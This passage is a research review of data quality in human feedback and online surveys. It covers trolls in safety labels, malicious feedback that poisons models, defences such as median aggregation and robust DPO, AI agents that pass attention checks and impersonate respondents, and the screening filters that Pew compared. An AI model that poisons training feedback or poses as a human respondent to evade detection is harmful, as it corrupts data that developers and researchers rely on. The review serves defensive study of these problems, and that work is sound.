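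The labels alone don't show which cluster of messages is safe. Suppose two camps of users always disagree. One camp calls 140 of the 200 messages safe, and the other calls the remaining 60 safe. The labels would be the same whichever camp was lying, and if trolls may be the majority, the larger camp isn't necessarily the honest one. Ilagan therefore assumes that the larger cluster of messages is the safe one, on the grounds that any decent chatbot produces safe messages more than half the time.

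If this assumption is wrong, the model reverses the labels and treats the trolls as reliable. Ilagan notes that the assumption could fail in a small batch of data. It would also be a poor assumption for red-teaming data, in which most messages may be unsafe, and it would not work for ordinary preference data. If a developer shows two responses in random order, the first is better about half the time, so the two clusters should be about the same size. The developer would need another way to tell which cluster is which, such as a few trap questions.

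The method also needs several labels for each message, and users may have to read other people's conversations to provide them. Each user must have used both labels at least once, so the method has to drop trolls who mark everything safe. Ilagan did not have enough computing power to compare his model directly with the filters that Ju and colleagues had tested. Nobody can tell from simulated trolls how consistent real ones would be.

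### Malicious feedback to newer models

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one ordinary user could deliberately change a model's behaviour for everyone through prompts and ratings, once the developer trained on them. In the experiments, malicious feedback made small open models more likely to accept false claims and to write insecure code. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so that kind of routine check would not have revealed the problem.

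The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data. Honest feedback dilutes an attack only if it concerns the same subject, so thousands of honest ratings about recipes and homework do little to correct one person's false ratings about an obscure topic. A filter based on each user's overall record could also miss that person if most of their other ratings were honest.

The effect was usually weaker when the models answered open questions than when they chose between two options. Hillel and colleagues did not test any defences, and commercial developers may have safeguards that outsiders cannot see.

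One defence is to limit how much any one person can influence the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) studies people who misreport their preferences to pull a model towards their own views. They want influence rather than amusement, so they are not necessarily trolls, but their false ratings can be just as harmful. The paper proves that, in the worst case, one such person can make an existing training method perform almost arbitrarily badly.

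They propose estimating each person's preferences separately and then using the median. If five people's estimates on some scale are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 100, the average is 24 but the median is still 5, so the last person gains nothing by exaggerating. Under certain assumptions, their version removes most of the incentive to lie. But they also prove that any method that never rewards lying can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction, where *k* is the number of people.

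Developers can also limit the influence of individual comparisons without knowing who made each one. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who reverses some of the choices in preference data. They don't try to identify the reversed choices. Instead, they calculate how much each comparison could affect training if someone had reversed it, then remove the most influential comparisons or give them less weight.

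For a simplified class of models, Yang and colleagues proved a limit on how far the attack can move the trained model from one trained on clean data. The developer has to guess the largest number of choices that an attacker could have reversed. If the guess is too low, the guarantee is too weak for the actual attack, but a higher guess discards more honest data. The method removes comparisons between the most different responses, and the model may learn the most from those.

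## Answers written by AI in place of the person

Trolls, impostors and careless respondents give their own answers, but a contributor can instead paste the question into a chatbot and submit its answer, or let software fill in the whole form. The result is usually fluent and on topic, and may be correct.

### Three kinds of AI involvement

People often discuss AI in surveys as a single problem. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish three cases:

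1. A person takes the survey but uses AI for help with some answers, typically the written ones.
2. A person gives the survey link to an AI agent, a program that can operate a website by itself, and the agent completes the survey.
3. An agent operates inside a survey panel with no person involved. It needs an account with a believable history and has to complete survey after survey without the panel noticing.

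The third case is much harder than the second, because panels such as Prolific keep records of each member's identity, devices and past behaviour. Surveys open to anyone with the link lack this protection. In September 2025, a podiatry research team opened such a survey and expected about 60 responses. After three weeks they had 32. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and the team suspected that AI had generated most of the responses, according to *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research*.

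### Why a correct answer can still be noise

When a respondent uses a chatbot to answer a researcher's question about drones and privacy, the answer may be better argued than most people's, but the dataset records an opinion that the respondent may never have held. Lin (2026) notes in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that researchers have long treated careful, coherent answers as good data, and that this rule no longer works.

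AI answers also resemble one another. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people on Prolific and MTurk about drones. The answers that probably came from AI covered more themes than the others (a median of four against one) but expressed them in more similar ways. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, pairs of suspected AI answers averaged 0.54 and pairs of other answers 0.35. Suspected AI users were also less likely to want drone operators to delete their data (11%, compared with about 30% of the other respondents).

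This similarity can make labels worse even when the AI is more accurate than the annotators. If five annotators label each item and each is independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But if three of them copy their labels from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time and gives all three the same answer, they always form the majority. The final label is then right only 90% of the time.

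When annotators use a chatbot to choose their labels, the developer doesn't get the human judgment they paid for and trains on the chatbot's judgment instead. If that chatbot tends to rate long answers higher, the reward model learns to do the same, and the next chatbot trained with it writes longer answers. Velutharambath and colleagues expect AI help to cause fewer problems when a task asks for facts that anyone could look up, or when the researcher wants to study how people and AI work together.

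### Westwood's AI respondent

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI respondent that posed as a different invented American each time. He gave it 20 standard attention checks, 300 times each. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

Westwood also used AI respondents to repeat an experiment on whether people would support a military strike on another country. In an earlier study of real people, support was about 9 percentage points higher when the target was not a democracy. Among the AI respondents, the difference was 34 points. When Westwood asked the model what the researchers expected to find, its answer was correct in more than 84% of trials. People who click at random shrink the difference between two groups, but these AI respondents exaggerated it in the direction the researchers expected,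 which makes the error harder to notice.

Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 AI respondents could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average. A one-point lead among 1,600 people is a lead of 16, so 17 extra answers for the other candidate reverse it. Seventeen human liars would have the same effect, but AI respondents are cheaper, at about five cents per survey by Westwood's estimate.

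He did not test the AI respondent on a live panel, so his results don't show how long such a respondent would last on a panel that checks its members. He acknowledges that an attacker would need accounts and that the panel would have to select them for the survey. To save time, he generated the answers for his experiments without going through a survey website, although he included an example of the program entering answers on one. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that the agent "evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time", but that figure refers only to the attention checks.

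### The dispute over Westwood's findings

Westwood's paper appeared in the journal PNAS. In February 2026, the journal published a letter by Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, which extended Westwood's warning to experiments that measure reaction times. The researchers had tested 39 Prolific participants. People's reaction times usually include a tail of slow responses and tend to be similar on neighbouring trials. Several participants' data lacked some of these patterns and looked more like data the researchers had simulated, so the researchers suspected bots.

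Chetverikov then compared Van der Stigchel and colleagues' data with results from a similar offline task and concluded in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that the suspicion of bots was unfounded. Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that their evidence could not establish that bots were present, but they kept their warning and supplied videos of bots performing three typical experiments. The videos are evidence that such bots are possible, but not that any took part in the original study.

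Westwood and Frederick had meanwhile replied to the first letter in PNAS, arguing that contamination was real and substantial. They had used typing speed and pasting to detect AI use on one platform. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* reports that they found a 4.4% rate of AI use and projected that this would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. For a result that is a simple percentage, that would require the AI-assisted answers to differ from the others by about 52 points. Some questions can produce a gap that large, but on many the gap will be much smaller.

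Rothschild and colleagues submitted their own letter on 27 February 2026. They made three objections:

- **Definitions.** Westwood had demonstrated that an agent can complete a survey, but warned of agents operating undetected in panels.
- **Benchmarks.** Researchers already have tested ways to detect and reduce AI use, and Westwood and Frederick gave no sign of having applied them before they calculated their rate. A typical researcher would probably see less AI use after routine checks.
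- **Reproducibility.** Westwood withheld code, and Westwood and Frederick did not supply their questionnaire, sampling method or analysis.

PNAS rejected the letter on 22 May, and Rothschild and colleagues published it as submitted. They disclose that one of them, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific and that Rothschild used to advise the company.

The first objection is convincing, since Westwood did not test his agent on a panel. The second is weaker, because researchers need the rate before screening to know how much a screening system has to catch. The objection about code is only partly fair, because Westwood published the code that generates and analyses the answers. He withheld only the scripts that submit them to a survey website, to prevent misuse, so outsiders can check the 99.8% figure but not how well the agent enters its answers.

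Gordon and Rothschild face a similar complaint about a study they took part in, Prolific's comparison of survey platforms, which used the company's own checker to look for AI agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the checker flagged about 16% of responses on MTurk and fewer than 1% elsewhere. In a test, it had caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood declined to join the study, objecting that Prolific had a financial interest in the outcome and that outside researchers could not test the checker.

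Gordon doubts that even the MTurk responses came from modern chatbots, and suspects older, scripted bots instead. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three chatbots his team tested on the survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

### How many respondents are agents?

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) based their estimate in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* on tests that other researchers can inspect. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that agents often failed but people rarely did. They then gave the survey to respondents from seven platforms.

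| Respondents | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

These failures may include real people as well as agents. If 2.4% of the real people on Prolific also failed, about five of the 12 Prolific respondents who failed were honest. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group could also be due to chance. People at home may fail without using an agent if they look up an answer or paste text. MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, had a failure rate too high for false positives alone to explain.

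One expert, who knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, built an agent that the tests never caught. The agent took 22.5 minutes to finish the survey, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Running it would lose money, but someone who wanted to influence a poll might accept the loss. Fifty completed surveys would cost a little over $300, although the attacker would still need the panel accounts.

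### How often crowd workers use AI for help

Some estimates of AI assistance are much higher. Veselovsky and colleagues asked MTurk workers to summarize texts and estimated that 33% to 46% had used AI, based on keystroke records and a text classifier. Xu and Malkin, who cite this result, point out that summarizing is not a typical survey task. Chatbots also summarize well, so the task may tempt more people to use them than a question about their own lives would.

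In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants said they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions. The survey covered about 800 people on Prolific, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. About a quarter said they used AI sometimes and fewer than 10% very frequently. The most common reason was that they needed help expressing their thoughts. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% of Prolific participants said they used AI to generate or choose answers, 73% said they did not use it at all, and the rest said they used it for minor wording changes.

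*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* has the most direct evidence. The study compared the times of ChatGPT chats by 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, with records of their 712,930 study submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. An AI model then judged whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. It had contributed at least once for 68% of the workers, but to only 1% of submissions. The 5% of workers who used it most often for answers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

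Even if a third of workers admit to using AI, nearly all submissions may be written without it. If 34 of 100 workers each use AI in three of every 100 studies, about 1% of all submissions involve AI. The rate may be much higher for a developer who buys one long writing task than for a researcher who runs a short opinion poll.

People also seem to underreport their use of AI. The same researchers surveyed 2,500 other Prolific workers, and 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study. Workers in a second group reported how many statements on a list were true, without saying which. By comparing lists with and without the statement about AI, the researchers estimated 14%. But about 63% of workers use ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, as in the chat histories, the figure for all workers would be at least 43%. This may be too high because the 408 workers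 were experienced and had already told Prolific that they used ChatGPT, but it is far above both survey results.

The 1% figure may be too low, because three quarters of the 408 workers also used another chatbot more than once a month, and the researchers could not see those chats. But the researchers selected people who use ChatGPT regularly, which probably raised the rate.

AI use appears far more common on MTurk than on Prolific. In the same survey, Xu and Malkin flagged 83.7% of MTurk workers and 8% of Prolific participants for possible AI use. They flagged people who copied survey text and also pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted an answer to every written question, or who admitted using AI. Some MTurk workers may have said they used AI only because they were clicking at random. Pasting alone is also weak evidence of AI use. In a Prolific pilot study in *Recognising and mitigating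 LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste something on a page with an open question, but some may have been looking up a word or moving their own text.

### What reduces AI use

Xu and Malkin asked one group of 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and detected no AI use in that group. They suspected only four people of using AI in the group that wasn't asked, so chance could explain much of the difference. Veselovsky and colleagues found that showing the question text as images and blocking copy and paste reduced AI use but did not end it.

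Blocking copy and paste can also leave the researcher with worse answers. When Xu and Malkin disabled it on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of workers still used AI. The block also did not make unwilling workers do the task, and 29.4% of the responses contained bare answers such as "yes" to open questions or irrelevant text, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

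Workers currently risk little by using AI. In the study of ChatGPT histories, researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions for payment, about the same rate as for other submissions. They paid for all 60 assisted submissions in which the instructions visibly prohibited AI and a payment decision had been made.

Many of the researchers who collect the data are unsure what to do about AI-written answers. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44% of researchers had noticed such answers. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed them. Of the 44 who had noticed, 41 had expected the problem and 31 had taken precautions, most often a warning or attention checks. Afterwards, 25 excluded the suspect answers and six kept them without special treatment. Seventeen rejected the workers' submissions,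 and 13 took no action. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

### Contractors who trained OpenAI's models with AI

Companies that supply annotators can be stricter about AI use. Cox's (2026) report for 404 Media, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, draws on internal documents and interviews with contractors who rate and criticize ChatGPT's responses. Some of the projects have more than 10,000 contractors. Two contractors told Cox people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time", and another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

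Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so. Cox does not report how many people used AI or how much of their work reached OpenAI's training data. The contractors were anonymous, and three people cannot represent a workforce of thousands, but the dismissals are evidence that the problem also affects paid expert work.

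A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes picked the worst one to sabotage the training. A rule against AI use would not cover either behavior.

One document told contractors who review other people's work not to use AI detection tools, because the tools "are not reliable". It told them to look instead for signs such as repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work, and to judge the overall pattern. They were also not to explain their suspicions to the suspected contractor, since that would make AI use easier to hide. An honest contractor with a repetitive style therefore has little chance to learn what went wrong or defend their work.

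### False accusations

People are not obviously fairer judges than software. In an early test, reported in *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2024), people correctly identified the source of questionnaire answers 76% of the time. Xu and Malkin had two people rate the answers in their survey. The raters missed 11 participants whose pasting or admission pointed to AI, and suspected six who showed neither sign.

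Fast work is a poor sign of AI use in particular, though many researchers rely on it. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with six for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users finish sooner. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI generated responses in my study* warns that behavioural signals alone wrongly flag fast typists and people who work from notes.

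The best detection software has improved a great deal. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, reviews audits of the detector Pangram. The largest found that Pangram wrongly flagged about one in 10,000 human texts as AI-written. An audit by the research organisation Epoch AI found no false positives in 495 human passages, though Pangram missed 10% of AI passages imitating a particular author. A 2023 study, based on 91 essays, found that other detectors were biased against non-native writers of English. Pangram's own audits, including one that covered 15,420 documents by students writing in English as a second language, have not found this problem.

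These results apply to texts of at least 50 words. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the median answer to one typical open question was 12 words long for people and 31 for suspected AI users. Text detectors also can't assess ratings and multiple-choice answers, which were involved in more than half of the assisted submissions in the ChatGPT histories.

Even a small error rate matters when few people cheat. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers come from AI and a detector catches 90% of them. If it also flags 1% of human answers, it wrongly flags 99 answers and correctly flags 90. If it flags only one in 10,000 human answers, it wrongly flags about one. But the 408 workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each over the years. Even at that lower rate, if every submission included a text long enough to check, an honest worker would have about a 16% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, so a single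 flag is a poor reason to close an account.

A collector can also draw the wrong conclusion about a person when the detector is right about the text. Pangram detects whether AI wrote the words, not who had the idea. An annotator who writes her judgment in Portuguese and has a chatbot translate it will submit AI-written English. Her answer is still good data if the developer wanted to know which response she preferred, but not if the developer wanted examples of how people write.

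## Screening out unreliable contributors

Data collectors can turn away contributors they distrust at the start, stop them partway through or delete everything they submitted. Many collectors don't explain how they decide. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a review of hate speech datasets, found no clear account of quality checks for 69 datasets, about half of those it reviewed.

Most filters screen people rather than individual answers, on the assumption that someone who fails one test has probably answered other questions badly. That assumption is partly true. *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources* followed students at a US university over several months. Of 33 students who had failed an attention check in the first session, 16 (48%) failed another a month later, compared with 54 (17%) of the 322 who had passed. But those 54 were most of the students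 who failed the second time, and a filter based on the first session would have missed them.

### Why a good filter can remove mostly honest people

Suppose that 1,000 people take a survey and 100 of them are bogus respondents, who make no effort to answer truthfully. A filter catches 80% of the bogus respondents and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. It removes 170 people, 90 of whom are honest. The filter still improves the data by cutting the share of bogus respondents from 10% to 2.4%, or 20 of the remaining 830 people.

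A pollster might be happy with this result, but a platform that closed every account it flagged would punish more honest people than dishonest ones.

In general, let *b* be the share of people who are bogus, *c* the share of those whom the filter catches and *f* the share of honest people whom it flags. The share of honest people among those removed is

f(1 − b) / (cb + f(1 − b))

The share of removed people who are honest grows as bogus respondents become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 people were bogus, as in a good panel recruited at random, the same filter would remove eight of them and 99 honest people. The collector would lose more than a tenth of the sample to reduce the bogus share from 1% to 0.2%.

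Collectors rarely know *c* or *f*, because they would first have to know who is bogus. They can estimate *f* by giving the test to people they have good reason to trust. Researchers testing for AI agents did this by having 211 people take a survey in person.

### Trap questions

Some trap questions tell people which option to choose. Others contain a claim nobody could truthfully make, such as having been born on 30 February. Researchers also hide unusual instructions in the text above a question.

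Honest people sometimes fail attention checks. Curran and Hauser (2019) asked people to think aloud while they answered these questions, and some gave valid reasons for answers that researchers would have counted as careless. CloudResearch reports that some people in the study agreed with "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns" because they were paid every two weeks, and that others were unsure what "parabanjology" was but didn't want to rule out an interest in it.

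CloudResearch recommends a plain instruction to choose a certain option instead. This is fairer to honest people, but AI agents and anyone who reads the question can easily pass. In Pew Research Center's 2020 study, only 1.4% of all respondents failed such a check, and most bogus respondents chose "Silver" as instructed. Kennedy and colleagues found that 76% of the bogus respondents passed both this check and a speed check. Together, the two checks removed 29% of the bogus respondents in the survey panels and only 7% on the crowdsourcing platform.

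One failed check may be a slip, so many researchers exclude people only after two. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), crowd workers labelled posts about well-being in bundles of 30 with three checks in each, and the researchers dropped the labels of anyone who failed two. Suppose honest people fail each check 5% of the time and careless people 50% of the time. Excluding everyone who fails at least one of three checks removes 88% of the careless people and 14% of the honest ones. Requiring two failures removes fewer than 1% of the honest people but only half of the careless ones. This calculation treats the failures as independent, but someone who struggles with the language of the survey may fail all three checks for that reason.

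The length of the surrounding text also affects how many people fail an attention check. Rettig and Blom (2024), in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, tested 4,026 members of a German panel recruited at random from the population. An instruction above a question about leaving the European Union told them to click on the survey's logo instead of answering. When the instruction stood alone, 79% clicked the logo, compared with only 41% when it came near the end of a 347-word text. The study assigned the versions at random, so the people who saw the long text were not a more careless group, but most of them had not read as far as the instruction.

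### Items with known answers

Annotation projects often mix items with known answers, called golden questions, into the ordinary work. These questions can test whether a person is doing the task correctly and paying attention.

Groen, Dalpiaz and colleagues (2025), in *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback*, hired crowd workers to sort app reviews by the kind of problem or request they described. The first page consisted of ten test items, and on later pages one item in ten was a test. Of the 711 workers who started, 555 (78%) passed and went on to the real work, while the rest failed or left. Even after screening, the label most workers chose matched the researchers' own for only 55% to 72% of sentences in the harder sorting tasks. The workers who passed may have been trying, but sorting complaints about software is difficult without training.

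A short test also measures accuracy poorly. Suppose the pass mark is seven out of ten. An annotator who is right 80% of the time will fail about 12% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time will pass about 38% of the time. With 30 test items and a pass mark of 21, these figures fall to 6% and 18%. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test items should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker supplies, which gives ten for 100 labels and 30 for 900.

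Good test items take time to write, so collectors reuse them, and workers learn to recognize them. Workers can also tell one another which items are tests. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) mentions this collusion as a known weakness.

With preference data, it is also often impossible to say for certain which of two responses is better. The same paper proposes a way to find comparisons whose answer is highly certain. But these will mostly be easy comparisons, and an annotator can answer these correctly while guessing at the close ones. A troll like the "master" type in Meta's simulations, who reversed labels only on difficult messages, could also answer them correctly.

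Attention checks can also miss careless raters when the correct answer is one they would give anyway. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked people to rate whether generated images were harmful, and its five attention checks included a harmless picture of a dog. A rater who marked everything "Not harmful" could pass checks like this without looking, so the researchers also flagged anyone who chose that answer more than 35 times. But some people do see little harm in most images, and the project wanted to record different views of safety. So the researchers reviewed suspicious raters by hand and considered whether their mistakes were reasonable, for instance because a rater had chosen "Unsure" or explained the answer in a comment.

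Researchers can also use test items for teaching. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a five-country project in which 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase were attention tests. The researchers mainly responded to poor work with more guidance, but they removed more than 350 annotators who failed several checks.

### Response times and patterns

Checks on speed and answer patterns need no extra questions. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military AI in nine countries, excluded people who finished in less than a third of the median time. It also excluded people who gave the same answer throughout a grid, but only if they were very fast or the grid contained statements worded in opposite directions. These rules removed 1,388 people, and attention checks removed another 241.

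The condition about opposite wording protects people who sincerely agree with every statement, but researchers don't always include it. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) treated the same rating on all five dimensions of a model's response as a sign of disengagement, and removed about 25% of its recruits through this and other checks. Whether such a rule is fair depends on the dimensions. High marks for both helpfulness and rudeness would be suspicious, but an attentive person could easily give high marks for both helpfulness and clarity.

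People who know about the check can avoid it by moving between neighbouring options, the habit that Kay blamed for contradictory answers on MTurk.

A time limit works only if attentive people are slower than inattentive ones, and often they aren't. Rettig and Blom compared their logo test with a common cutoff of 0.3 seconds per word. The two methods agreed on 83% of people. Another 10%, about one in six of those who had read the text, followed the hidden instruction but were too fast for the cutoff. Of these fast readers, 44% were highly educated, compared with 33% of the whole sample. The remaining 7% of the sample passed the time check but didn't follow the instruction.

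In the crowdsourced sample of Pew's 2020 study, bogus respondents took a median of 701 seconds, compared with 489 for everyone else. Kennedy and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that workers who hide their location may have trouble reading English or be multitasking.

A stricter minimum time would have helped only a little. The median respondent took seven minutes, and Kennedy and colleagues flagged anyone who took less than three. Raising the cutoff to four minutes would have caught 25% of bogus respondents instead of 13%, but it would also have flagged 5.6% of all respondents instead of 1.5%. Since only about 4% of the sample was bogus, roughly four in five of the people flagged would not have been bogus.

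### Devices, networks and outside records

A survey website can record a visitor's browser, device and network address without asking for them. Data collectors use these details to look for people who hide their location, take part twice or run known AI agent software.

Blocking repeated network addresses assumes that each address belongs to one person. Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* that hundreds or even thousands of users may now share a single address, because many internet providers assign the same address to multiple customers. A strict rule would admit only the first of these customers.

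Keeping only one interview per address also misses people who change address. Kennedy and colleagues searched for duplicate interviews by comparing answers to six written questions, and found 172 respondents who had probably taken part more than once. They had used 150 different addresses, so the rule would have removed only 22 of them.

Collectors can also compare what people say about themselves with outside records. In the United States, companies sell voter files, which are databases of nearly all registered voters. A pollster asks respondents for their name and address, looks for a matching record and discards anyone who has none, because people who give their real identity are probably honest in the rest of the survey as well. This check also excludes honest people who are not registered to vote or would rather not give a stranger their address, and it may miss someone who enters another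 person's details.

### Pew's comparison of three filters

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared trap questions, an automated prescreening service and voter-file matching on the same people. Pew Research Center surveyed 11,114 opt-in respondents in the United States from 14 to 19 November 2024, shortly after the presidential election.

The trap questions asked about four things that were almost certainly untrue of everyone. Six percent of respondents said they used Fizzypress, an invented social media platform, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a railroad agency that closed in 1920. Ten percent claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 8% to have served on a rare type of icebreaker. Anyone who said yes to at least one of these questions counted as bogus.

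In an earlier survey, Pew Research Center (2020) found that only 1% to 2% of opt-in and crowdsourced respondents chose Fizzypress or another invented site. The difference from 2024 may reflect a change in question format rather than a rise in bogus answers. Respondents to the earlier survey picked the sites they used from a list, whereas those in 2024 answered yes or no for each site, which gives yea-sayers more chances to say yes.

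Respondents were prescreened with Sentry, a CloudResearch service that asks a few questions before the survey starts and checks the respondent's device, browser and location. Sentry normally turns away people who fail, but for this study everyone was allowed to continue so that Mercer could calculate the effect of removing those who failed. Of those who failed, 70% had problems with their written answers and 47% were flagged for yea-saying. Only 10% had a duplicate network address, and 7% failed the checks for fraudulent behaviour.

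For the third filter, 49% of respondents agreed to give their name and address, and Pew found 73% of those in a voter file.

| | No filter | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average primacy effect | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
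| Problematic written answers | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

The primacy effect is the extra share of people who choose an option when it comes first. Mercer averaged this effect over 13 questions. On one of them, when the option saying undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally came first, 43% of respondents chose it, compared with 34% when it came second.

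Trap questions did about as well as prescreening while removing far fewer people. Many of the extra people prescreening removed may have been honest, or at least did little harm to the results.

Both methods reduce yea-saying partly because they screen for it. A person who says yes to everything will also claim to have visited the space station, and the prescreening tests for yea-saying directly. The prescreening's better result on written answers may have a similar cause, because it includes a written question. The drop in the primacy effect is more convincing because neither filter selects people by the order in which they saw the options in the main survey.

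CloudResearch also supplied the sample, drawing it from Cint's Lucid Marketplace, so the company had a commercial interest in both the respondents and one of the filters. Pew did the analysis, though, and the result didn't favor the company, since four free questions worked about as well as its filter. The removal rates probably wouldn't apply to a panel that vets its members more strictly than this marketplace does.

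### Why voter-file matching made the data worse

Voter-file matching mostly removed people who had declined to give their address, and most of them were honest. Only 3% of those who declined said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give it. On the immigration question, the primacy effect was 2 points among those who declined, compared with 9 for the whole sample. Someone who says yes to everything will also agree to give an address, which a careful reader may well hesitate to do.

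Matching respondents to voter records did not make up for this loss. The rate of yea-saying was about 12% both among people who agreed to give their details and among those whose details matched a record. Some bogus respondents had supplied accurate details, although not necessarily their own. The damage was greatest among people who said they were under 30. Of those who remained after matching, 25% had said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 10% before any filter.

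Mercer tested voter files only as a way to remove bogus respondents. They can still be useful for other purposes, such as finding out whether someone has voted before.

### When removing bad data makes an estimate worse

All three filters made the survey's estimate of the election result less accurate. Before filtering, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump were tied at 48%, which was right for Harris and 2 points too low for Trump. Harris led by 3 points after filtering with trap questions, and by 6 and 7 points with the other two filters.

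Two errors had been cancelling each other out. The honest part of the sample contained too many Harris supporters, while bogus respondents disproportionately said they had voted for Trump. Among people whose written answers were problematic, Trump led by 29 points. If the 82% who passed the trap questions favoured Harris by 3 points, the 18% who failed needed to favour Trump by only about 14 points to produce a tie. This rough calculation ignores the weights Mercer applied to each sample.

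Bogus respondents sometimes favour Democrats. When an earlier Pew survey asked about the 2020 election, people who said yes to almost everything favoured Joe Biden by between 34 and 51 points. Mercer suggests that they name whoever won. The 2024 survey listed the candidates in random order, so its bogus respondents were not picking the first name.

Filtering also made the estimate of turnout worse. Before filtering, 84% of people who said they were registered reported voting, compared with a better estimate of about 77%. Trap questions and prescreening each raised the figure to 87%. The answer "voted" came last in the list, so bogus respondents who picked options near the top had been lowering the figure towards the better estimate.

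A filter can therefore remove bogus respondents and still make an estimate less accurate. A pollster who judged the filters only by how closely the survey matched the election result would have kept the bogus respondents. But their errors offset the other bias only by luck, and would not do so on every question or in every election.

### Who gets removed

Filters remove some groups at higher rates than others. In Pew's study, trap questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic White respondents. The difference was 19 points for prescreening and 6 points for voter-file matching. Trap questions and prescreening were also especially likely to flag people who gave their age as 18 to 29.

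Mercer, like Courtney Kennedy, thinks that many bogus respondents falsely claim to be young or Hispanic. He does not conclude that people who really belong to these groups answer surveys badly. If he is right, the filter mostly removes impostors and leaves the groups more accurately represented.

Pew's 2020 study supports this reading. The share of people who chose an invented website rounded to zero in both randomly recruited panels, so honest people rarely fail this kind of test. The pattern for education also fits. Trap questions flagged people who claimed a college degree 11 percentage points more often than those with some college education, although highly educated people were more attentive than others in Rettig and Blom's random sample. False claims of having a degree would explain the difference, but the two studies used different kinds of checks.

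Critics worry that screening excludes real members of some groups. Testing this requires people who have little reason to lie about who they are. A study of US students nearly meets this requirement, because it did not select anyone by race. In an online survey of 407 students, 21.2% of those who identified as Black or African American failed at least one attention check, compared with 10.5% of the others. A second study tested 528 students in a laboratory and found failure rates of 15.5% and 8.2%, respectively.

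These students were probably not impostors, so here the filter would have removed real members of the group. In the online survey, excluding everyone who failed a check would have reduced the share of Black students from about 28% to 25%. It would not clearly have improved the data, since the scales were about as reliable with those students as without them, and correlations between the answers changed in no consistent direction. The study did not establish why Black students failed more often. Hispanic students did not fail significantly more often than others, which is compatible with Mercer's explanation, but there were only 32 of them in the first study and 58 in the second.

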